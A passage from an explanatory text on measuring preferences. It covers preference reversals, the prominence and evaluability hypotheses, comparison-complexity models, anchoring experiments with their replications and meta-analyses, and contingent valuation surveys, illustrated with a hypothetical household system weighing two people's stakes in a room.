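Ranking removed most of the usual reversals but made the opposite kind common. People chose the $-bet in only 33 per cent of pairs, so the overall rate of reversals still halved, from 36 to 18 per cent. They ranked the $-bet above its partner in 25 per cent of pairs. If overpricing were the only problem, rankings and choices should have agreed apart from random noise, which would not produce reversals so heavily in one direction.

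### The more important attribute

The other explanation began with a study Slovic published in 1975. He had people adjust pairs of options until both were equally attractive, and later had them choose one from each pair. The options included baseball players described by batting average and home runs, and typists described by speed and accuracy. If the options really were equal, people should have chosen each about half the time, but they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important attribute.

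Tversky, Sattath and Slovic turned this into the prominence hypothesis, which holds that the more important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. One of their problems concerned road safety in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents:

| Programme | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

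When people chose between the programmes, 67 per cent picked X. Other groups saw the same table with one of the four numbers missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply which programme they would choose if they saw the original number. For example, someone who fills in $40 million as the cost of X finds X as good as Y at that cost, so they should prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4 per cent of the people who did the matching task preferred X.

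The two tasks also imply different values for safety. Programme X prevents 70 more casualties than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. Most people who chose were willing to spend that much, but nearly everyone who matched gave an answer implying that it was too much. A government trying to learn how strongly its citizens cared about road safety would draw opposite conclusions from the two groups.

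Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggested that people reason differently in the two tasks. Someone choosing can take the programme that saves more lives, which is easy to do and to justify. Someone filling in a missing cost has to decide how much money a life saved is worth. Researchers disagree about whether the effect extends to gambles. If it does, the prominent attribute would be the probability of winning, which would help explain why people choose P-bets, and choices would have a bias of their own.

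### Weights that depend on the task

Both explanations fit a more general idea called contingent weighting, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the task. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, write it as a formula. The value of a bet that pays an amount *a* with probability *p* is

log *p* + *α* log *a*,

where *α* takes one value for choosing and another for pricing. When *α* is 1, the probability and the amount have equal weight. When it is below 1, the probability counts for more.

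Kim and colleagues had 24 people make 100 choices between bets and state 100 selling prices. The average *α* was 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices. A difference of that size is enough to reverse the order of two of their bets:

| Bet | Value when choosing (*α* = 0.77) | Value when pricing (*α* = 1.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 84% chance of $20 | 2.13 | 2.91 |
| 24% chance of $70 | 1.84 | 2.95 |

*The values use natural logarithms.*

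The formula describes the reversal well but does not explain why the weight changes or identify a correct weight. A person might have one true *α* that both tasks distort, or might have no settled view of how to trade money against probability until a task requires one.

### Seeing options together or separately

Choosing also differs from pricing in that people who choose see both options at once, whereas people who price usually see one at a time. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee separated this difference from the form of the answer by always asking for a buying price. In one example, he used two second-hand music dictionaries, the first like new with 10,000 entries and the second with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay an average of $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Among people who saw only one, the order was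 reversed, with averages of $24 for the first and $20 for the second.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. The second dictionary gives people another number of entries to compare with the first. A man in the 1971 experiment gave a similar explanation when he said that he had viewed a bet differently when he was not comparing it with another. So when the system asks Ana and Ben each for a price, it must also decide whether to describe one use of the room or both.

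### Where people look and how long they take

A task that changes the weight of an attribute may also change how much people attend to it. Schkade and Johnson tested this in 1989 with software that hid each probability and payoff until the participant moved a mouse over it. People spent 56 per cent of their time on payoffs when pricing and 51 per cent when choosing. Slovic adds that the difference was significant when people reversed their preferences and small when they did not.

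Kim and colleagues used an eye-tracker instead, so that people could look at the numbers freely. When choosing, people looked at a bet's probability an average of 4.3 times and at its amount 3.9 times. When pricing, they looked at the probability 6.1 times and at the amount 6.7 times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a larger difference in the experiment that compared pricing with ranking, where the average ratio of looks at payoffs to looks at probabilities was 1.42 for pricing and 0.73 for ranking. In *Visual attention and time preference reversals*, Zhou, Li and Liu (2021) found that attention to the size of delayed payments also differed between choosing and pricing.

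This evidence fits contingent weighting, but people can look at a number more without giving it more weight. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, prices reflected probabilities and amounts almost equally, even though people looked more at the amounts. It is also unclear whether looking at a payoff makes people give it more weight, since they may look longer because they have already decided that it matters. Kim and colleagues suggest controlling where people look to see whether reversals become less common.

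People generally take longer to choose between two options that are close in value to them. A small error in pricing is also more likely to reverse the order of two bets if they are close. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, therefore predicted that choices that conflict with a person's prices would be slower than choices that agree with them. Among 141 people, choices were slower in the usual reversals, but in the opposite reversals they were clearly slower under only one of the two payment schemes.

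In a second experiment with 215 people, ranking the bets instead of pricing them greatly reduced the usual reversals, but choices that conflicted with the rankings were still slow. According to the paper, imprecise evaluations make reversals possible, and overpricing the $-bet makes most of them go in the same direction.

If slow choices indicate weak preferences, these results are hard to reconcile with the 1971 ratings, in which people said they preferred the P-bet just as strongly before a reversal as at other times. The experiments used different bets, so the findings do not strictly conflict, but they cast doubt on whether ratings and decision times measure the same thing. The evaluation task also affected how quickly people chose. The median choice took 13.4 seconds for people who priced the bets and 9.6 seconds for people who ranked them with no mention of prices, although both groups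 faced the same choices.

### What makes a comparison hard

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, trace many of these effects to the difficulty of comparing an option with a price. In their theory, two options are easy to compare when the difference in their values is large relative to how dissimilar they are. If *v* is the value of an option and *d* measures dissimilarity, the ease of comparing *x* and *y* increases with the ratio

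|*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)| / *d*(*x*, *y*).

In one of their examples, phone plan A costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte of data, and plan B costs $10.95 plus $4.45. For a customer who uses 10 gigabytes a month, A costs 5 cents more in fixed fees but $10 less in data, so it saves $9.95. The dissimilarity is the sum of the two differences regardless of direction, $10.05, and the ratio of the saving to the dissimilarity is 0.99. Plan C costs $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte. Compared with B, it costs $21.05 more in fixed fees and $28.50 less in data. It saves $7.45, almost as much as A, but the dissimilarity is $49.55 and the ratio only 0.15. The customer has to weigh two large differences against each other to find a modest advantage. The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good in every respect, so there is nothing to trade off.

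Shubatt and Yang tested the theory by asking people to choose between phone plans for a known pattern of use, so that one plan was cheaper. People chose the more expensive plan about 5 per cent of the time when the ratio was near its maximum, and about five times as often when it was lowest.

Difficult comparisons affect valuations differently from choices between two options. Researchers often measure valuations with a price list, which shows a column of rising prices. In each row, the person chooses between the option and that amount of money, and the row where they switch to the money gives their valuation. Someone who can't tell how the option compares with most of the prices has little reason to switch near the top or the bottom, so difficult comparisons pull valuations towards the middle of the list.

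This can produce the usual reversal. A 19 per cent chance of $23.50 and a 94 per cent chance of $4.75 are both worth about $4.47 on average. The first bet is very unlike a sure sum, and someone unsure of its value might consider anything from nothing to $23.50. The middle of that range is $11.75, so uncertainty pushes the price up. The second bet is easy to price because it is almost a sure $4.75.

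If this is right, changing the units should change which bet people overvalue. Shubatt and Yang had 151 people choose between bets like these and value each bet in one of two ways. Some named a sure sum that would be as good as the bet, and others named an equally good chance of winning $24. A small chance of $24 is easy to compare with a small chance of $23.50 but hard to compare with a near-certain $4.75. When choosing, people mostly preferred the safer bets. Those who named sums gave higher ones for the riskier bets, but those who named chances of $24 gave higher ones for the safer bets, so the reversal disappeared. The same thing happened when 152 people valued delayed payments in units of time instead of money.

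The answers in probabilities agreed with the choices, but this doesn't show that they were accurate, because the theory predicts errors in probability answers as well as in money answers. If someone were indifferent between the two bets, valuing them in money would make the riskier one look better, and valuing them in chances of $24 would make the safer one look better. Two methods can therefore agree because one happens to be biased toward the bet the person prefers.

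### Four equivalent formats

A later experiment, reported in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2026), measured only valuations, without comparing them with choices. In it, 252 people valued four pairs of lotteries, each with a risky lottery and a safer one with the same expected value. In one pair, the risky lottery was a 2 per cent chance of $30 and the safer one a 20 per cent chance of $3. In another, they were an 18 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $27.

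People valued the lotteries in four formats. In two, they found the prize that would make a fixed chance of winning (20 per cent or 50 per cent) as good as the lottery. In the other two, they found the chance of winning a fixed prize ($30 or $40) that would be as good as the lottery. Anyone with consistent preferences who likes larger prizes and better chances should rank the lotteries the same way in all four formats. A better lottery takes a larger prize to match in the first two formats and a better chance to match in the other two.

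Each format instead produced its own pattern. The table shows which lottery the majority valued more highly:

| What people named | Safer prize of $3 or $6 | Safer prize of $24 or $27 |
|---|---|---|
| An amount, with a 20% chance of winning it | Risky | Safer |
| A chance of winning $30 | Safer | Risky |
| An amount, with a 50% chance of winning it | Risky | Risky |
| A chance of winning $40 | Safer | Safer |

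A researcher who used only the third format would conclude that people like risk, and one who used only the fourth would conclude that they avoid it. Individuals also answered inconsistently. For the pair with the $3 prize, 73 per cent ordered the lotteries differently in those two formats.

Ordinary random noise can't easily explain a figure that high. Suppose a person truly prefers the risky lottery, and each format gives the right order with a probability of 0.7. The two formats disagree if exactly one is right, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. As long as each format is right at least half the time and the errors are independent, the probability of disagreement can't exceed 0.5. Shubatt and Yang compared pairs of formats in 12 cases where the majority patterns conflicted. The rate of disagreement was above 0.5 in all 12 cases, and significantly so in six.

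The experiment has some limits. The stakes were small, with an average bonus of $0.87 and only a one in five chance that a person's decisions would count. Shubatt and Yang also inferred some of the valuations. They did not ask people to value a 20 per cent chance of $3 in the format where the answer was obviously a 20 per cent chance of $3, so in the first two formats all the error came from one lottery in each pair.

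### How hard comparisons compress valuations

The model in the 2026 paper explains that error. A person has a true valuation but can't observe it directly. They compare the lottery with various prices, and each comparison tells them that the price is too high, that it is too low, or nothing at all. Hard comparisons are more likely to tell them nothing. The person is left with a range between the highest price they know is too low and the lowest price they know is too high, and they report the middle of it. If *v* is the true valuation, and the range extends *b* below it and *t* above it, the stated valuation is

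*v* + ½(*t* − *b*).

For someone who cares only about expected value, the 2 per cent chance of $30 is worth the same as a 20 per cent chance of $3. Suppose they are asked to name that equivalent amount, and can tell that $1 is too low and $15 is too high but are unsure about everything in between. They will answer $8, the midpoint, which is 3 + ½(12 − 2). The safer lottery is a 20 per cent chance of exactly $3, so they seem to prefer the risky one. For the 18 per cent chance of $30, the true answer is $27, near the top of the possible range, so uncertainty lowers their answer and they seem to prefer the safer lottery. When people instead name a chance of winning $30, the risky lottery is easy to value and uncertainty distorts their answer for the safer one, which reverses both results.

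With realistic settings, the model reproduces all four patterns in the table. Shubatt and Yang also show, partly by proof and partly by calculation, that it rules out the opposite inconsistencies, so it could not have fitted every possible result. It differs from a simple tendency to answer near the middle of a list because it predicts little distortion when the options are easy to compare. For example, a 79 per cent chance of $30 is hard to compare with sure sums but easy to compare with 80 per cent chances of various amounts. Shubatt and Yang suggest that the model can also be seen as a formal version of the compatibility effect.

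The model assumes that each person has a stable, complete underlying order of preference that is the same in every format. Its main version also assumes that people follow expected utility theory. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their results could mean either that preferences change with the format or that the errors are biased, and they explore the second possibility. They argue that several existing theories of changing preferences can't produce the patterns they found. But that doesn't rule out every such theory, and a good fit to the data can't confirm the model's assumption that preferences are stable. The prominence hypothesis conflicts with another of their assumptions, that difficulty makes direct choices noisy without biasing them.

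### Levels and differences

If the model is right, a single valuation is unreliable, but the difference between two valuations can still be informative when both are equally hard to make. For example, a researcher can ask people for the sure sum that is as good as an 80 per cent chance of $30, and then for the amount that makes a 25 per cent chance of winning it as good as a 20 per cent chance of $30. The second question is the first with every probability divided by four. Someone who follows expected utility theory has the same true answer to both, and in the model the two questions are equally hard. Both answers may be too low, but on average they should be too low by the same amount, so a difference between the averages would show that people's preferences depart from expected utility theory.

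A common test of attitudes to risk does not meet this condition. Researchers often compare the price a person puts on an 80 per cent chance of $30 with the bet's expected value of $24. The bet is harder to value than a sure $24, so a price of $20 might reflect a dislike of risk or only the difficulty of the question.

This result is not enough for stake weighting. It allows researchers to reject the claim that two true valuations are equal, but equal averages do not prove that the valuations are equal, and an observed difference may not be the same size as the true one. The condition of equal difficulty would also be hard to meet for two people. Suppose Ben has rented rehearsal rooms for years, while Ana has never paid for a place to work. Ben can easily compare the room with sums of money, but Ana can rule out only very low and very high prices, so her answer will tend towards the middle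 of the range that seems possible to her. The gap between their prices would then depend partly on how much each cares and partly on how familiar each is with paying for rooms.

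## Experiments with arbitrary anchors and market prices

Someone who can rule out only very low and very high prices still has to name one. An irrelevant number seen beforehand can change the price they name, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. People who saw higher numbers then gave higher estimates of the percentage. Most people don't know the correct answer to that question. Pricing something in plain view ought to be easier, since the price depends on what the thing is worth to the person answering.

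### Prices and social security numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 MBA students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning prices. Each student turned the last two digits of their US social security number into a price, so 34 became $34. The students said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random draw decided which of the two answers counted, and the rules gave students a reason to state their maximum honestly, as in the casino game.

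| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

*Average willingness to pay.*

Each fifth contains only about 11 students, but across the whole class, students with numbers above the median named prices 57 to 107 per cent higher than the others did, depending on the product. Yet more than 95 per cent of students put a higher price on the keyboard than on the trackball, and on the rare wine than on the average one.

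Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. In their explanation, a student has only a range of acceptable prices for each product, say $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her number is 25, the price falls within both ranges, so she could answer yes or no to either wine. Suppose she says yes to the average wine. To be consistent, she then has to say yes to the rare wine at $25 too, and name a higher price for it. Her later answers follow sensibly from a first answer that could easily have been different.

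### Sounds people had already heard

The students might have been guessing what the products cost in shops. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used a sound with no market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. In one experiment, 132 people heard 30 seconds of it. Some then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others said whether they would for 50 cents, and the rest saw no figure. Everyone then named the least they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. If the computer drew a price above that minimum, they heard the sound and were paid real money.

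People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents and 44 cents for those with no anchor. All three groups asked for more when the sound was longer, and by similar proportions. They priced each length three times and heard the sound whenever they won the draw, but the gap between the groups did not close.

In another experiment, with 90 students, the sounds were ten times as long, the payments were raised to match, and the anchor was the first three digits of the student's social security number. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and the rest asked for $5.76. The order of the sounds also affected the prices. Students asked for $5.56 to hear the 300-second sound when they had just priced a 100-second one, but $3.65 when they had just priced a 600-second one. They seem to have picked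 a rough figure for the first sound and then scaled it up or down for the others.

The first anchor still affected prices after people had considered later ones. In a third experiment, 44 students priced three sounds after considering 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order or the reverse. For the last sound, those who had begun with 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who had begun with 90 cents and just considered 10 asked for 63. This fits the idea that people try to be consistent with their first price. These experiments with the shorter sounds lasted about 25 minutes, so they can't show whether an anchored price lasts for weeks.

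### Orderly ratios and arbitrary levels

The mean price of the rare wine was 1.36 times that of the average wine among students with the lowest numbers, and 1.35 times among students with the highest. But the difference between the two prices was $3.09 in the first group and $9.64 in the second. Judged by that difference, students with high numbers preferred the rare wine about three times as strongly, although their taste in wine should not depend on their social security numbers.

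A simple formula captures the pattern. Suppose that the price a person states for an option *x* is

*k* × *s*(*x*),

where *s*(*x*) reflects how the person compares the options and *k* is a multiplier that the first number helps to set. The ratio of two prices from the same person is *s*(*x*)/*s*(*y*), because *k* cancels out. So does the ratio of one price difference to another, which is what an interval scale needs. But the difference between two prices is *k* × (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)), so if *k* triples, the difference triples too.

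Stake weighting compares one person's difference with another's, and *k* does not cancel when it differs between them. Suppose Ana has just seen an advertisement for a $20 desk, and Ben has just seen one for a $200 drum kit. Their prices for the room could differ for that reason alone, even if each of them answers every question consistently. If anchors work this way, stated sums of money have a slightly different unit for each person, although money was supposed to supply the common unit that separate scales lack.

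Dividing each person's figures by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do, would remove *k*, but it would also remove real differences between people, and we can't determine from the prices how much of the variation in *k* is real.

The formula is approximate. It fits the prices of the sounds well when the anchor changes but less well when the order of the questions changes. On average, people who priced the short sound first put the 600-second sound at 1.9 times the price of the 100-second one, while those who priced the long sound first put it at 2.6 times.

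It is also unclear whether an anchor affects anything besides the prices people state. After pricing the longer sounds, the 90 students ranked 300 seconds of the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. Their ranking had almost no relation to their anchor. In the experiment with three anchors, people chose between the sound and having a finger squeezed painfully in a vise, and again the anchor made no significant difference. Both results suggest the anchor changed how much money people asked for without changing how bad they found the sound, though the samples are too small to rule out a modest effect.

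The problem also arises without money. In the last experiment, 59 people compared various durations of the sound with drinking an unpleasant mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Half had first considered a choice between a medium-sized drink and one minute of the sound, and the other half had considered the same choice with three minutes. On average, the first group would tolerate 82 seconds of the sound to avoid drinking, and the second group 162 seconds. Asking Ana how many hours of housework the study was worth to her could therefore have the same problem as asking her for a dollar amount.

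### Whether an experience is good or bad

In all these experiments, people knew whether they wanted the thing. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, tested whether even that could depend on the question. They told 146 students that their professor, Ariely, would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. Half said whether they would pay $2 to attend, and half said whether they would attend if paid $2. Everyone then learned that the reading would be free and said whether they wanted to know the time and place. Of those who had considered paying, 35 per cent wanted to know, compared with 8 per cent of those who had considered being paid.

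In a second experiment, students priced readings of different lengths. Those who had first considered paying offered money on average, and offered more for longer readings. Those who had first considered being paid asked for money, and also asked for more for longer readings, so each group's prices look sensible when viewed alone.

Students might have taken the wording of the first question as a hint about the quality of the reading. In a third experiment, the professor therefore read a sample aloud, and students saw both questions on the same page. They answered one or the other depending on whether their social security number ended in an odd or an even digit. The effect remained. Of those who had considered paying, 49 per cent were willing to attend for free, compared with 9 per cent of those who had considered being paid.

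However, the average value of the reading was negative in both groups, at −$1.13 and −$4.46. The first question changed the answer for a large minority, but it did not make most students want to hear the reading. Ariely and colleagues also chose the reading because it was ambiguous, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad. Ben, for example, is unlikely to decide he would need to be paid to take the music room.

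### Attempts to repeat the result

*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the product experiment in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, with anchors that a computer generated at random. When 79 students named selling prices for six products, the correlations between anchor and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. In the original experiment, all six were significant and ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Among 78 other students who named buying prices, the anchor had no significant effect for any product. It also had no significant effect on the selling prices that 108 people named for six simple lotteries.

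Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is real but small, and that it disappears for familiar things such as simple lotteries. Their samples were too small to be conclusive. With 78 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.2.

In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) looked for the cause of the disagreement. They had 116 students consider a price taken either from their social security number or from a card drawn from a deck numbered 0 to 99. Some students took part in class and others in a laboratory. On average, each extra dollar in the anchor added 19 cents to the price a student would pay. Neither the source of the number nor the setting made a significant difference. In another experiment, students who first recalled what they had paid for similar products were no less affected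 than the others.

Yoon and colleagues combined their first two experiments with three earlier ones and found that the effect of the anchors did depend on how much of the realistic range of prices they covered. In their first experiment, an anchor of $25 for a box of chocolates was higher than 91 per cent of the prices people would pay, and $75 was higher than 99 per cent. Both were so high that people had little reason to respond to them differently. For a keyboard, the same anchors fell at 24 and 91 per cent, so one looked cheap and the other expensive. The anchors in the UCLA experiment covered less of the realistic range than those in the other studies, which may explain some, but not all, of its weak result.

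*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports a larger test with 316 people in Amsterdam. Each person rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, which made it obvious that the number meant nothing. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. People with anchors above the median asked for €6.07 on average, and the others for €5.79. Each extra euro in the anchor added about 2 cents to the asking price, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents.

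That interval excludes the 19 cents per dollar found in the American experiment. The die produced prices well below and well above what most people wanted for the wine, which cost €6 or €7.50 in shops, so a narrow range of anchors can't explain the difference. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest instead that anchors affect valuations when people think they are informative. In an earlier experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, about a third of participants said they had thought their social security number was informative.

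The results with the deck of cards are harder to explain this way. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that the instructions did not rule out a connection between the card and the true price. They may be right, but drawing a numbered card is not obviously less random than rolling a die, and students who drew cards were affected at least as much as those who used their social security numbers. An experiment that used both procedures with the same products and instructions would help settle the question.

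### How large the effect is

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27, smaller than in the early studies. If the relationship is linear, anchors account for about 7 per cent of the variation in the prices people state. The studies' results varied much more than chance would explain, partly because the studies used different kinds of anchor.

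| Studies | Number | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53 | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| Random anchor | 23 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| Fixed anchor with no explanation | 20 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.43 |
| Anchor with some relevance to the value | 10 | 0.42 | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| No financial incentive | 31 | 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.41 |
| Real incentive for every participant | 8 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.28 |

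The effect looks weaker when people have money at stake, but Li and colleagues found that incentives made no discernible difference after controlling for other ways the studies varied. Anchors in different units from the answer, such as a tax rate shown before a question about dollars, had less effect.

Li and colleagues found that random anchors have an effect, whereas Ioannidis and colleagues found none in their review of 19 studies with real incentives. Li and colleagues count social security numbers as random, but Ioannidis and colleagues classify them as anchors that people may think are informative. Only the UCLA and Amsterdam experiments remain in Ioannidis and colleagues' category of clearly uninformative anchors, so their finding of no effect depends on the work of two research teams.

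A much larger review, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, collected 2,601 results on judgments of every kind, including estimates of facts. On average, high and low anchors moved people's answers apart by 0.83 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.38 when the two groups are the same size. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results. But it was smaller or absent when the anchors were random numbers or when people had incentives, as they did in many of the pricing experiments.

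*Anchoring in payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016) reports 16 field studies with 21,997 people who could pay whatever they wanted for a product. In the results that Ioannidis and colleagues took from this work, people who saw a high anchor paid 13 per cent more on average than people who saw a low one. This effect is much smaller than the threefold differences of 2003. A 13 per cent difference could still change who gets the room if Ana and Ben care roughly equally, but it would not reverse a gap as wide as that between $80 and $300.

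Correcting for anchors would be simpler if they affected everyone equally. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, found that anchors had a larger effect on the wage demands of people with less education and less work experience. If that holds more widely, a system that relies on stated prices will measure some groups less accurately than others. Adjusting each person's answers separately is not yet practical, because the available tests of how easily someone is anchored are unreliable (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024, *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*).

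### Discovered preferences and shaped ones

Many economists expect such effects to fade as people gain experience. Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to discredit preference reversals, developed this idea in 1996 into the discovered preference hypothesis, which is that people have stable preferences but may need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them. In his account, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question may be impulsive or confused, and later answers come closer to what they wanted all along. If Plott is right, the system could learn how much Ana cares by giving her enough practice with questions that have real consequences.

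The markets that removed preference reversals seem to support him, but they also fit Loomes, Starmer and Sugden's rival explanation, that people who are unsure what something is worth to them move their bids towards the price they have just seen. Ariely and colleagues point out that people in Cox and Grether's auctions adjusted their bids in response to the market price.

A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by randomly assigning similar people to several markets for the same thing and starting each market with a different arbitrary number. If trading uncovers preferences, average valuations should become the same in every market, but people within each market should still disagree, because someone who dislikes wine has no reason to end up valuing it as much as someone who loves it. If trading shapes preferences, people within each market should come to agree, but average valuations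 should still differ between markets.

Ariely and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 53 students in eight groups. The students first considered hearing the unpleasant sound for either 10 cents or $1, and then bid against each other over nine rounds. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid. The average payment was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups, and these averages did not converge. But bids became more alike within seven of the eight groups, as shaping predicts. The sound has no shop price, so the students can't have been using each other's bids to estimate one.

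The experiment was small, though, and nine rounds may be too few for people to discover a preference. There is also some doubt about the earlier result that the experiment builds on, because when Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the study in which people priced the sound individually, they found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

The Amsterdam experiment used a more realistic market. After naming their first prices for the wine, people traded in groups of two or eight, where they could see every offer live, and then priced the wine again. Their prices differed from their group's original average by €2.06 before trading and by €1.64 afterwards. People in the larger groups gave less weight to their own earlier price. Ioannidis and colleagues note that Isoni and colleagues (2016) found that markets shape valuations of lotteries, and that Tufano (2010) found the same for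 an unpleasant drink.

A drift towards other people's prices can be rational. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that people may value the wine partly by its shop price, and other traders' offers are evidence of that price. They would then be learning about the wine rather than about their own tastes. In a stricter test, people would gain as much experience as they need and then see a new, irrelevant price. If they had discovered a stable preference, they should ignore the new price.

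Even a reasonable drift can be a problem for stake weighting. Ana and Ben would form a market of two, and if they saw each other's offers for the room, their prices would probably move closer together. Those prices would then show a smaller difference in how much they care than prices they gave separately.

### Ratings shown by recommender systems

Recommender systems, which predict what people will like, also show them numbers before asking for their opinion. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people a rating that supposedly came from such a system, then had them watch a television programme and rate it. Some of the ratings shown were arbitrary. People who saw higher ratings gave higher ratings themselves, even though they had just watched the programme. In another experiment, the researchers raised or lowered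 a system's predictions by various amounts, and people's own ratings shifted roughly in proportion.

The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which fits the view that anchors work best when they seem informative. In a later study by the same team, *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), randomly assigned ratings similarly changed how much people would pay for digital songs. Personalised recommendations that the researchers had altered did too, even when people had to listen to a sample first.

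A recommender system that learns from such ratings is partly learning from its own predictions. If it predicts four stars for a film and the prediction raises a viewer's rating from three stars to three and a half, the system records an error of half a star instead of a full star. The household system would have the same problem if it told Ana its estimate of how much she wanted the study before asking her. Her answer would probably move towards the estimate, making the estimate look more accurate than it was.

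## Surveys that put a price on public goods

Governments sometimes need a price for something that nobody buys or sells, such as clean air or a coast without oil on it. Economists estimate one by contingent valuation. They describe an imaginary market or a proposed programme to a sample of people, ask what each would pay, and multiply the average by the number of people affected. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey that asked a national sample of US households what they would pay to prevent another such spill.

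In 1989 a US appeals court agreed that polluters could owe compensation for losses to people who never visit the damaged place, as long as those losses could be measured reliably. Survey estimates of these losses can be very large. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) notes that average answers often fall between $20 and $50. With 100 million households, an average of $30 comes to $3 billion.

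Contingent valuation resembles stake weighting, since it adds up how much different people care and uses the total to influence a decision. It is also a hard test of whether people can state how much they care, because most have never bought clean air, no market price exists to check their answers against, and nobody has to pay the sum they name.

### Cleaner air or a better computer

Even the order of people's preferences can depend on how the question is asked. *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods. People tended to favour the consumer goods when asked what they would pay for each improvement, but the cleaner air when asked directly which of the two was more valuable or which they would pay more for. Slovic reports that when the alternative was a better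 computer, 41 per cent of participants chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

Slovic attributes the choices to prominence, since people can find nobler reasons for choosing clean air. He attributes the prices to a better computer bringing a price to mind when better air does not. So some of the support for clean air may come from a wish to give a respectable answer, and some of the computer's price may come from remembering what computers cost. We can't explain the conflict by saying that one question was about money and the other about a different kind of value, because one version of the comparison also asked about payment.

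### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

If these answers measure how much people want something, people should usually say they would pay more to get more of it. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992) with shoppers at two malls near Atlanta. The shoppers read about a rule that would require covers on ponds of waste oil, where migrating waterfowl land and die. Depending on the version, the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The mean amounts people said they would pay were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The means work out to 4 cents a bird for the smallest number of birds and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest.

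Answers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so the survey could have missed a real rise of $20 or $30. But even a rise of that size would be tiny compared with a hundredfold increase in birds. In a second experiment, people said they would pay an average of $144 to reduce the harm from small oil spills and $95 to reduce the harm from all spills, including large ones.

Exxon paid for this research because it expected claims based on contingent valuation. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that the company did not influence what they studied or how. Other teams have also found little sensitivity to quantity. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, collected several examples:

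| What people would pay for | Quantity multiplied by | Stated payment multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Saving waterfowl from oil ponds | 100 | 1.1 |
| Protecting wilderness areas in four western US states | 57 | 1.28 |
| Preventing non-fatal road injuries in the UK | 3 | 1.29 |
| Reducing the risk of death from chlorinated water | about 600 | 4 |

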